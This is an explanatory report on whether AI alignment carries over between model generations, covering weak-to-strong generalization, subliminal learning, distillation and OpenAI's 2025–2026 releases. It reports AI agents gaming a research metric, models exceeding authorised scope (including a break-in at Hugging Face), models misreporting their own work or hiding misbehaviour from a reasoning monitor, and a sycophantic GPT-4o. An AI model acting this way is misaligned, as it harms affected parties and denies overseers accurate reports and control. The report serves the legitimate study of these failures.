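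Their experiment with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo learnt no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' solutions. Refined solutions worked better, but not as well as solutions from a capable model. However, other researchers have proved under different assumptions that training on weak labels is enough, so the proof against the method shows how it can fail but not that it always does.

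The bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lead to similar practical advice. The supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The developer should not train the student for too long on the supervisor's labels.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask where the student's advantage comes from. In their simplified theory, a model is a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the correct answer is one particular direction. A model with random parameters starts out almost at right angles to it and makes no progress even with correct labels. Pretraining moves the starting point close enough for training to pull the model towards the correct direction. If μ measures the strength of that pull and φ the bias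 in the weak supervisor's labels, the theory guarantees progress only while the model's distance from the correct direction is greater than

φ / μ

With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.2. Halving the supervisor's bias lowers this limit to 0.1, but collecting more labels from the same supervisor doesn't change it.

Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two open model families. Early checkpoints could not outperform a weak supervisor, but the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. Most new flagship models have had at least as much pretraining as their predecessors, so they should have this ability too. This gives some support to the hope that old supervision will still be very useful for new models, but on this theory the supervisor's bias still limits how well they can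 do.

Burns and colleagues also found that, on many of the seven language tasks they tested, their largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. For tasks that pretraining already covers this well, a developer needs very little human input, new or old.

### Training on a smaller model's answers

Most of these experiments use labels on a classification task. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and other institutions instead trained a larger model on full answers written by a smaller one, with no human feedback for the larger model. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a similar pair from the Llama 3 family.

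A small model's answers contain its weaknesses along with its good behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers compared the small model before and after it had been through preference training. When choosing each word, they favoured the words that preference training had made more likely:

score = (1 − α) · log(p_after / p_before) + α · log(p_after)

Suppose preference training raises the small model's probability for the word "first" from 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves its probability for "the" at 0.4. Ordinary sampling would favour "the". With α = 0.5, "first" scores about −0.05 and "the" about −0.46, so the method favours "first". The larger model trains on the resulting answers and then learns to prefer them to its own. On two instruction-following benchmarks, the method improved on the starting models by about 16.5% on average.

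This is good evidence that a smaller model can improve a larger one's behavior without new human feedback. It is weaker evidence about a new generation, because a new flagship starts as a base model, while the larger models here, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, had already been through their developers' full post-training. The size gap was also small, a little over a factor of two in parameters.

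### Agents searching for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had AI agents do the research. The supervisor was Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen 3-4B-Base, which, unlike the students in the last experiment, had not been through post-training. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two Anthropic researchers first spent seven days on the four most promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. The agents then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

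According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a separate work environment and access to a shared forum and a server that evaluated their results. The researchers gave each copy a deliberately vague starting direction.

A PGR of 0.97 would mean that weak labels were almost as good as correct ones on the kind of data where the 2023 methods did poorly. But there are reasons to discount this score. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, so an agent that tries hundreds of ideas and keeps the ones that score well is using those labels indirectly. A developer with a new flagship model does not have correct labels for the behaviour in question unless people produce them. Anthropic warns about overfitting to the metric and reports that the agents gamed the score in ways its researchers had not anticipated. The Decoder also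 reported in its headline that the results then "vanished in production".

The 2023 team faced the same problem on a smaller scale. They checked their methods against correct labels many times while developing them, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

Anthropic expects the hard part of such research to shift from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. People would then have much the same job as in the company's later study of ten alignment failures, where they chose the failures and the benchmarks.

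### Whether a small model is a fair stand-in

Much of the criticism of the 2023 experiments is about their use of small models in place of human supervisors. Burns and colleagues raised several of these points themselves.

Small models may make different mistakes from people, and the result depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In one experiment, the team created several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. The student ignored random errors and did much better than its labels, but it quickly learnt errors that followed a simple pattern, such as getting the longest questions wrong. Human errors often follow patterns, as when Anthropic's workers rewarded evasive answers. The team proposed checking the analogy by using young schoolchildren to supervise a strong model, but left this for later.

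A strong model could also learn to predict its supervisor's answers instead of learning to do the task. In the team's own experiments, larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. But the team thought human supervisors might be easier for future models to imitate, because people wrote so much of the training data. To test an extreme case, they included the supervisor's answer in every question. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

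GPT-5 supervised by GPT-4 would fall somewhere between these cases. A new flagship model's pretraining data probably includes a lot of text written by earlier chatbots, which would make an older model's habits easier to imitate than those of the small unreleased models in the experiment.

The tasks may also have been too easy, because the students had probably seen human-level performance during pretraining. Web pages contain plenty of science questions with answers, for example, but no examples exist of performance beyond the human level. In reply, the team ran an experiment with an image model that had learnt from pictures without labels. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% accuracy, supervised this much better model and brought it to 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGR was 42%, so some generalization occurs when the student has never seen the task. The objection also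 matters less for GPT-4 and GPT-5 than for superhuman systems, because most of what people want from an assistant today appears in its training data.

The most serious gap is that all of these figures measure whether a model gives the right label or a good answer, not what it intends. A model can accurately predict which replies people consider honest and still mislead them when it acts for itself. Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models have no long-term goals and are not already pretending to be aligned, which is one of several assumptions they say are not necessarily valid. Somerstep and colleagues cite work linking training on weak labels to deception. No PGR could show that a model isn't deceptive, since a deceptive model could score perfectly on the test.

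### What success would mean for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Jeon and colleagues give GPT-4 supervising GPT-5 as an example of how the method could be useful today. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPT-4 reward model trained on old human comparisons matches people's choices on 65% of pairs of GPT-5's answers, and that a GPT-5 reward model trained on fresh comparisons would match 75%. If OpenAI instead trained a GPT-5 reward model on the GPT-4 model's labels, it would match 66% with a PGR of 10%, typical for the ChatGPT data in 2023, and 73% with a PGR of 80%, as on the language tasks.

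If the two reward models started out only three points apart, even the poor result would mean a loss of less than three points. Old supervision could therefore be adequate despite a low PGR, so long as GPT-4 can judge GPT-5's answers nearly as well as fresh raters can. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how large that gap is for any pair of flagship models.

A developer would also need some fresh human judgments to check whether the method had worked, though far fewer than for training. With about 2,000 comparisons, it could estimate a reward model's accuracy to within roughly two percentage points. At $1 to $10 each, these would cost $2,000 to $20,000. They would not test whether the reward model stays accurate when another model is trained against it. That would take a full training run and people to judge the result.

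Such a scheme would still reuse the human comparisons behind GPT-4, along with the old refusal policy they reflect. If weak-to-strong generalization worked well, people would need to supply new judgments only where the policy has changed or where the task is beyond the older model's ability.

No laboratory appears to have reported relying on a weaker model to supervise a released one. Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. The nearest published case is still Anthropic's trial with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early Claude Opus 4.8, which were not a generation apart. Companies disclose so little about where their preference data comes from that the lack of reports is only modest evidence that they do not use older models this way.

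## What passes from one generation to the next, and what has had to be trained again

An older model can shape its successor even when no one uses it to supervise training. Its answers and what people write about it online end up in the next model's training data, and the developer keeps most of its rules and procedures from one model to the next. If enough behaviour were passed on in these ways, a developer would need little new human input for each generation.

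### Why behaviour might persist by default

Companies present their written principles as provisional. OpenAI intends its Model Spec to apply zero to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to change its constitution for Claude in important ways. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the behaviour these documents call for will still shape much more capable models. It describes four kinds of inertia.

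Direct inertia works through training data. Companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful attempts and train later models on them. Forethought argues that this data can carry values even though developers select it for correctness. It points out that a student model has picked up a teacher's intentions even after experimenters removed every example in which the teacher acted on them. In other experiments, a student learnt a teacher's liking for a target even though a filtering model had been told the target and tried to screen the data for it.

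Forethought also draws on the persona selection model, the theory that training a model to give a certain answer teaches it to be the kind of character who would give that answer. For example, if an older model habitually mentioned its doubts while solving physics problems, a new model trained on thousands of those solutions might become more candid about its doubts when a user asks about a medicine.

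Text about AI on the web is another way behavior passes directly from one generation of models to the next. In experiments, models trained on writing about misaligned AI behave somewhat worse, as if the descriptions applied to them. Post-training removes most but not all of this effect. Descriptions of Claude or ChatGPT might similarly influence later models of the same name, though this is speculation.

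The other three kinds of inertia act on people:

- Inside a company, lawyers, engineers and executives have already agreed on the existing rules, and the training pipeline suits them. Billions of conversations have also exposed most of their faults, so a large change would carry more unknown risks than a small one.
- Users dislike change, and software developers build products that assume a model will go on refusing certain requests. OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o for this kind of reason.
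- Once the public expects a behaviour, such as political impartiality, a company or government that tries to remove it will attract attention.

Forethought worries most about a period in which AI systems rapidly design their own successors. Managers making urgent decisions might train each model to follow its predecessor's rules because that seems cautious, and a vastly more capable system could end up with rules written for a much weaker one.

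Only direct inertia concerns whether desired behaviour passes to a new model by itself. The other three keep the target the same, but the developer still has to train the new model to meet it. They do reduce the need for new human input, because a company that keeps its old rules needs to ask people for fewer judgments.

OpenAI has changed its models' style from one release to the next despite users' expectations. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the company's guides describe GPT-5.6 as generally more concise than GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra as tending to give detailed answers with lists and tables, and GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise than earlier models. OpenAI released the last three between July and November 2026, and suggested that developers moving to the newest one revisit instructions such as "be concise". However, style is easy to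 notice and retrain, and Forethought concedes that inertia is weak for such behaviours. It expects more trouble with broad attitudes and goals, which are harder to counter with a set of examples.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The most surprising evidence for direct inertia comes from experiments on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes them, the experimenters told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a student model on these numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

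The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which the experimenters fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another team found it in a small Gemma model from Google.

But Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student had to start from the same model, or from very similar ones. A student built on a different model learnt the numbers without acquiring the taste for cats. Their mathematical explanation shows why the starting point matters. Let Δ be a small change to the teacher's parameters that gives it the trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the number prompts respond to each parameter at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs then shift by JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η towards those outputs, its own parameters change by η·JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the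 student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · (η·JᵀJΔ) = η·|JΔ|²

which can never be negative. So the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about.

A toy model with two parameters illustrates this. Suppose parameter a controls fondness for cats, parameter b controls something else, and the output on a number prompt is a + b. Raising the teacher's a by 1 raises its output by 1. A student that starts with the same parameters and learns to match the output raises both by 0.5, so it becomes fonder of cats. In a model with a different internal arrangement, the output might be b − a. Learning to match the same increase would then lower a by 0.5, making the student less fond of cats.

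A newly pretrained flagship model does not start from its predecessor's parameters, so hidden traits of this kind should mostly not pass from one pretraining run to another. They could pass between releases that share a base model, even if the later release has a higher version number. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, and an OpenAI developer told the experimenters that the two had the same initialisation.

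The effect may also be narrower than it first seemed. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small number of added ones. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its interface performs fine-tuning. If the title is right, a company that trains all of a flagship model's parameters might see little subliminal learning, even between models with the same base.

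### A fault that spread through training data

A new model can learn habits that are visible in an older model's text, even if the two models don't share a starting point. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit across several releases.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. While the company was checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked it to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases alarming, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

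ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose instructions asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

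OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. The company then reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught the habit again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

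OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality option, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit these mentions.

No one at OpenAI had decided that a model should talk about goblins, so this is a clear case of behaviour passing on by default. Reused answers transmit whatever earlier training happened to reward, which is a reason not to rely on them to pass on good behaviour. The tic was easy to remove because it consisted of particular words that a program could search for. A filter for flattery or overconfidence would have to recognise them in ordinary sentences, and Forethought's examples suggest that even a well-informed filter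 can let a trait through.

The repair also needed very little human feedback in the usual sense. Users complained, employees noticed something strange, and analysts identified the reward that caused it, without anyone having to rank thousands of pairs of answers.

### The cost of repeating the training

Even if little behaviour passes on by itself, developers might not mind repeating the training if it didn't harm a model's other abilities. Anthropic examined this in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. After RLHF, the small models did worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, a loss the company called an alignment tax. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before when the prompt had no worked examples, and about as well as before when it had some.

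The likely explanation is that worked examples already show a large base model what the questioner wants, and RLHF made the same ability available without them. A small model probably had less ability to draw out, and it lost some of what it had.

This finding suggests that developers of larger models have less reason to skip the training, and it weakens the old worry that gains in safety always reduce capability. It does not show that alignment passes from small models to large ones, because Anthropic had to train each size separately.

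But the 2022 tests consisted mostly of short questions, and a different drawback has since appeared in models that carry out long tasks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". A model that stops to ask permission will finish fewer tasks by itself than one that continues without asking. Making the model larger does not remove that conflict, because stopping to ask is what leaves the task unfinished.

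### New human feedback that made a model worse

OpenAI's sycophancy problem in April 2025 began with fresh human feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024, each with new post-training. The example answers for fine-tuning were "written by humans or existing models", and reinforcement learning rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec, and liked by users.

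The update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

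A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 points and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the ratings count for half, the frank answer wins 1.1 to 1.0. If they count in full, the flattering answer wins 1.4 to 1.2. Only the weight on the ratings has changed, but training now pushes the model toward flattery.

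OpenAI's tests didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and most users in a small trial liked the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they weren't specifically checking for sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

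The thumbs-up data was recent, came from people and rated answers from the model being trained. Earlier experiments on reward models had associated these properties with a good fit. The data failed because it measured whether users were pleased at that moment. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. So the freshness of feedback matters less than whether the developer has asked people the right question, as Anthropic had already learnt from its workers' preference for evasive answers.

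The rollback is also evidence that a model can lose good behaviour without a new generation, since an update to GPT-4o's post-training was enough to undo part of its alignment. OpenAI could recover the behaviour immediately because it had kept the old parameters. If a newly pretrained flagship behaves worse than its predecessor, going back to the old parameters also means giving up the new model's abilities.

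Most of the changes OpenAI then promised relied on people to test its models. It said it would treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, give more weight to experts' impressions, and consider letting volunteers try some models early. It also began adding a sycophancy test to its release process.

### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's releases in the second half of 2026 are the best-documented recent case, and involve a more serious fault. These models act as agents, using software tools and taking many steps over long periods without a person watching. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, and strengthened its alignment training and the standards models had to meet.

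OpenAI describes changes to GPT-6 Astra's alignment at several stages, from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded the scope a user had set in 48% of cases in one test, while Astra did so in none. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, a monitoring system flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

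Those two results measure slightly different things, but a fault that had vanished from a purpose-built test had only halved in something closer to ordinary work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulation.

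At the end of September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a job is done, but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it was less reliable in describing what it had done. OpenAI did release two smaller models in the series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, so it evidently did not consider the whole series unfit.

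According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI therefore thought it could fix the fault without pretraining again. The episode also showed that good results on scope in one release did not guarantee them in the next, even in the same series only weeks later.

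By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it had revised its Model Spec. It had also resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, this time without giving the models internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the model's system card, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. However, they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI had held GPT-6.1 back over problems with both scope and reporting, and it seems to have fixed the scope problem more fully than the reporting problem.

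The two new models also resisted jailbreaks less well than before, which OpenAI partly corrected by changing which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at hiding misbehaviour from a monitor that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are therefore a sign of decline, since a more capable model faces harder situations and its test results are less trustworthy. This is plausible for tests a model can recognise. Results from monitoring real work should be less affected, because the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

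OpenAI's account shows that it ran alignment training again but gives much less information about new human input. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the company trained the model to follow the conventions of fields such as law, sales and accounting when it produces documents. Professionals probably helped define or check those conventions, but that work served quality more than safety. Someone also had to decide what counted as the right behaviour on scope and honest reporting before training could reward it. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether people also rated the model's attempts or whether another model did all the grading.

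### Old faults and new abilities

The faults in these releases differ in how much they owe to what the models had newly learnt to do.

| Fault | Model | Depends on a new ability? | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and excessive agreement | GPT-4o, April 2025 | No | Restored the previous version and began adding a sycophancy test |
| Creature metaphors | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | No | Removed a reward and filtered the training data |
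| Weaker resistance to jailbreaks | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | Changed which high-risk requests the models refuse |
| Unreliable reports of its own work | GPT-6.1 Astra, and to some extent GPT-6.2 | Partly | Held back GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 with some of the fault |
| Going beyond the authorised task | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, working alone with tools | Held back GPT-6.1 and planned more reinforcement learning |
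| Hiding misbehaviour from a monitor of its reasoning | GPT-6.2 Astra, in some tests | Yes | Expanded its monitoring |

For the faults that need no new ability, people had stated the desired behaviour long before. The Model Spec, for example, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update. A developer has to train such behaviour into each model and check that it has survived, but could do most of this with old rules, old test questions and an AI grader. These cases support the premise that good behaviour does not persist without effort, but give little support to the idea that people must supply new judgments every time.

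GPT-4o's users mostly read one reply at a time, so no collection of their preferences would show whether an agent goes beyond its authorised task by, for example, creating an account on an outside service to finish a report. The guidance that Search Engine Journal describes for GPT-6.2 shows how detailed the new judgments have to be. GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear. Developers who want it to work alone can tell it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep going, but to ask if the scope changes greatly, if it is blocked or if a decision belongs to the user. It should also check before doing anything destructive.

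Someone had to work out those distinctions, and OpenAI leaves part of that work to the developers who write the instructions. But once the rule is written down, it can carry over to later models. A GPT-7 that works for a month instead of a day could probably start from the same rule and would need new ones only for situations that never come up in a day's work.

Honest reporting on completed work falls between what carries over and what has to be trained again. Truthfulness is among the oldest aims of alignment training, and InstructGPT's labellers already had instructions about it. But an agent that has tried 40 approaches, broken something and partly repaired it has much more to report than a chatbot that answers one question, and it can mislead a user by leaving things out. A rater would need to read the record of the whole job to notice, which makes fresh human feedback on this fault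 more necessary and more expensive.

Exceeding the scope of a task counted as a new kind of fault in earlier agents, but in GPT-6.1 it counts as an old fault that returned, because GPT-6 Astra had done well on OpenAI's test of it. The most likely cause is the effort to make the model less lazy, since any reward for finishing a job also favours a model that ignores obstacles it should respect. If so, the new training displaced something the old training had taught, as the thumbs-up signal did in GPT-4o. OpenAI had not announced a cause when it shelved the model.

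### Whether success on one model predicts success on the next

Some people who write about AI risk think the most important question in the field that experiments could answer is whether alignment work transfers between models. As a thought experiment, suppose researchers had spent one to five years on alignment with nothing more advanced than GPT-4o. Could they have found techniques that would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face if a company had applied them to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol? If so, alignment methods can survive a very large gain in ability. Otherwise, there is little reason to hope that people will align a system far beyond human ability on the first attempt.

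The main reply is that experience can show that a technique failed to transfer, but not that techniques will keep transferring, because that claim covers models that do not exist yet. Sooner or later a developer will take a step that nobody can reverse. Developers would avoid such a step if it closely resembled a past failure, so past failures will tend to be least informative about the steps they do take. Evidence of danger is also easier to get than evidence of safety, since a single breakdown is enough to show danger, while safety requires a great many things to go right. On this view, confidence has to come from understanding how a system works, not from its resemblance to earlier ones.

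This objection is logically correct, and OpenAI accepts a version of it in GPT-6 Astra's system card, writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. But the objection applies to any prediction from experience, including the prediction that a bridge will carry tomorrow's traffic. Engineers do not need proof, but they do need to know how far the evidence extends.

If a model commits no violations in 300 independent tests, its true violation rate is below about 1% by a standard statistical bound, with 95% confidence. The bound holds only for situations like those tested, and only if the model behaves the same when no one is testing it. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater awareness of evaluations makes the second condition less likely to hold, so its clean results are weaker evidence than the bound implies.

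The evidence about generations is thinner because there have been so few of them. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a run of n successes will continue as (n + 1) / (n + 2). If a method had carried over five times in a row, the estimate for the sixth would be 6/7, or about 86%. Even this assumes that the sixth step resembles the others. Five modest updates to one base model would be weak evidence about a newly pretrained model with a hundred times the training compute, so this objection is strongest when a developer treats the two as the same kind of step.

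The reply is too confident about refutation, though. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure showed that a particular combination of data, rewards and training did not preserve one behaviour, but not that the underlying method could not transfer. OpenAI apparently kept the base model and the general method, adjusted what it rewarded, and produced a successor that did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. A critic could call that a failure to transfer followed by a patch, and a supporter could call it a successful transfer that needed some tuning. The record fits both descriptions unless the two sides specify in advance how much adjustment a successful transfer allows.

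It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days and never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, so trial and error was an adequate way to learn from both. But the Hugging Face break-in affected another company before OpenAI understood what had happened. The reply therefore gives developers little reason to distrust experience on chat manners. It is a stronger argument when a model has more freedom to act and could do more harm before anyone noticed.

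The thought experiment could be run for real, at least on a small scale. A laboratory would give a team an old model and only the knowledge available when it was new, let the team develop its methods, and then apply them unchanged to a much more capable model. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published its parameters, but they could use successive generations of an open model. The team would have to be unaware of the later model's faults, since it could otherwise design training against them. That is hard to arrange now that the Hugging Face incident is public.

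The old model would also be incapable of many of the failures in question. GPT-4o could not sustain days of independent work with hundreds of other agents, so researchers would have had to train it against a failure they could describe but not observe. If a technique passed such a test, that would be good evidence for transfer across that one gap. If it failed, the researchers would still need to find out whether the technique was at fault or no one had thought to describe the right failure.

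## Whether smaller models inherit the alignment of the models they are built on

Companies that build flagship models have to align systems more capable than any they have trained before. Most other developers have an easier task, because a better model than theirs already exists. They can distil it by training a smaller model on its answers. If its owner has published its parameters (its "weights"), they can instead download and fine-tune it.

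A fine-tuned copy starts with everything its parent learnt, including when to refuse, but further training can wear some of this away. A distilled model learns only what the teacher's answers show, so if nobody asks the teacher a dangerous question, the student's training data won't include a refusal. Many developers combine the two methods by fine-tuning an open model on answers from a stronger closed one.

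### The teacher's answers and the student's own

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the developer trains the student to make that answer likely. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

−log q(y given x)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the answer. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 2.3, and at 0.5 it is about 0.7. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers uses the same loss. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so this works even with a closed model whose owner doesn't reveal its probabilities.

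A developer who can see those probabilities can train on them too, and they contain more information because they also show how likely the teacher was to write something else. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, write this loss as

average over the teacher's answers of [ log p(y given x) − log q(y given x) ]

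where p is the teacher's probability. This is the forward KL divergence.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher shows, for each token, how likely it would have been to write the same thing. The loss becomes

average over the student's answers of [ log q(y given x) − log p(y given x) ]

which is the reverse KL divergence. It has the same form as the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point in RLHF, with the teacher in place of the starting policy.

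Suppose the teacher refuses a certain dangerous request 98% of the time and the student refuses it 80% of the time. The forward loss is about 0.15 and the reverse loss about 0.30. Teacher-written text contains almost no harmful answers, so the student's harmful answers affect the forward loss only indirectly, by lowering its refusal rate. The reverse loss weights them by how often the student writes them. On-policy distillation therefore corrects the mistakes the model actually makes, as fresh comparisons of a model's current answers do.

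The developer has to keep the teacher running throughout training, but this can still take less compute than reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that a reward is one number for a whole attempt, while a teacher gives a signal on every token. Qwen3's developers estimated that distilling their small models took about a tenth of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning would have taken.

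### Alpaca, UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Open developers took up distillation in 2023, and within a few months they had used it to replace nearly every human contribution to post-training.

Researchers at Stanford released Alpaca in March of that year. They started from 175 seed tasks, had one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models produce 52,000 more tasks with answers, and fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on the result. People had written only the seed tasks, but OpenAI had already used human feedback to train the model that wrote the answers.

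UltraFeedback, a dataset from later in 2023, did the same for preference data. It contains four answers from various models to each of about 64,000 prompts, along with GPT-4's scores of the answers for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

Hugging Face's Zephyr, released that October, put the two kinds of data together. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, on conversations that GPT-3.5 had written, and then ran direct preference optimisation (DPO) on UltraFeedback. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is

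−log σ( β · log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

where π₀ is the model before this step, π is the model in training, β is a chosen constant and σ turns any number into a probability. If training doubles the chance of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

Zephyr, an early and influential small model, did very well for its size on chat benchmarks without any new human labels. Its developers aimed for helpfulness and said they had not considered safety. It picked up much of its teacher models' conversational style, but nobody checked whether it had also picked up their safety behavior.

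### A weak teacher behind the gains from AI feedback

Zephyr learnt from GPT-3.5's examples and then from GPT-4's judgments, so part of its improvement might have come from switching to a better teacher model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this on several open base models, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek.

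They used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. In the standard recipe, they fine-tuned each base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then ran DPO on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the other 90%. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. For nearly every base model, AI feedback produced a clear gain over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, in some cases more than ten percentage points.

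Sharma and colleagues then skipped the feedback and fine-tuned the base models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. These models did as well as or better than those trained with the full recipe. When the team used GPT-4's answers for the first step and its preferences for the second, the preferences added little or nothing. The same happened when they used Claude instead of GPT-4.

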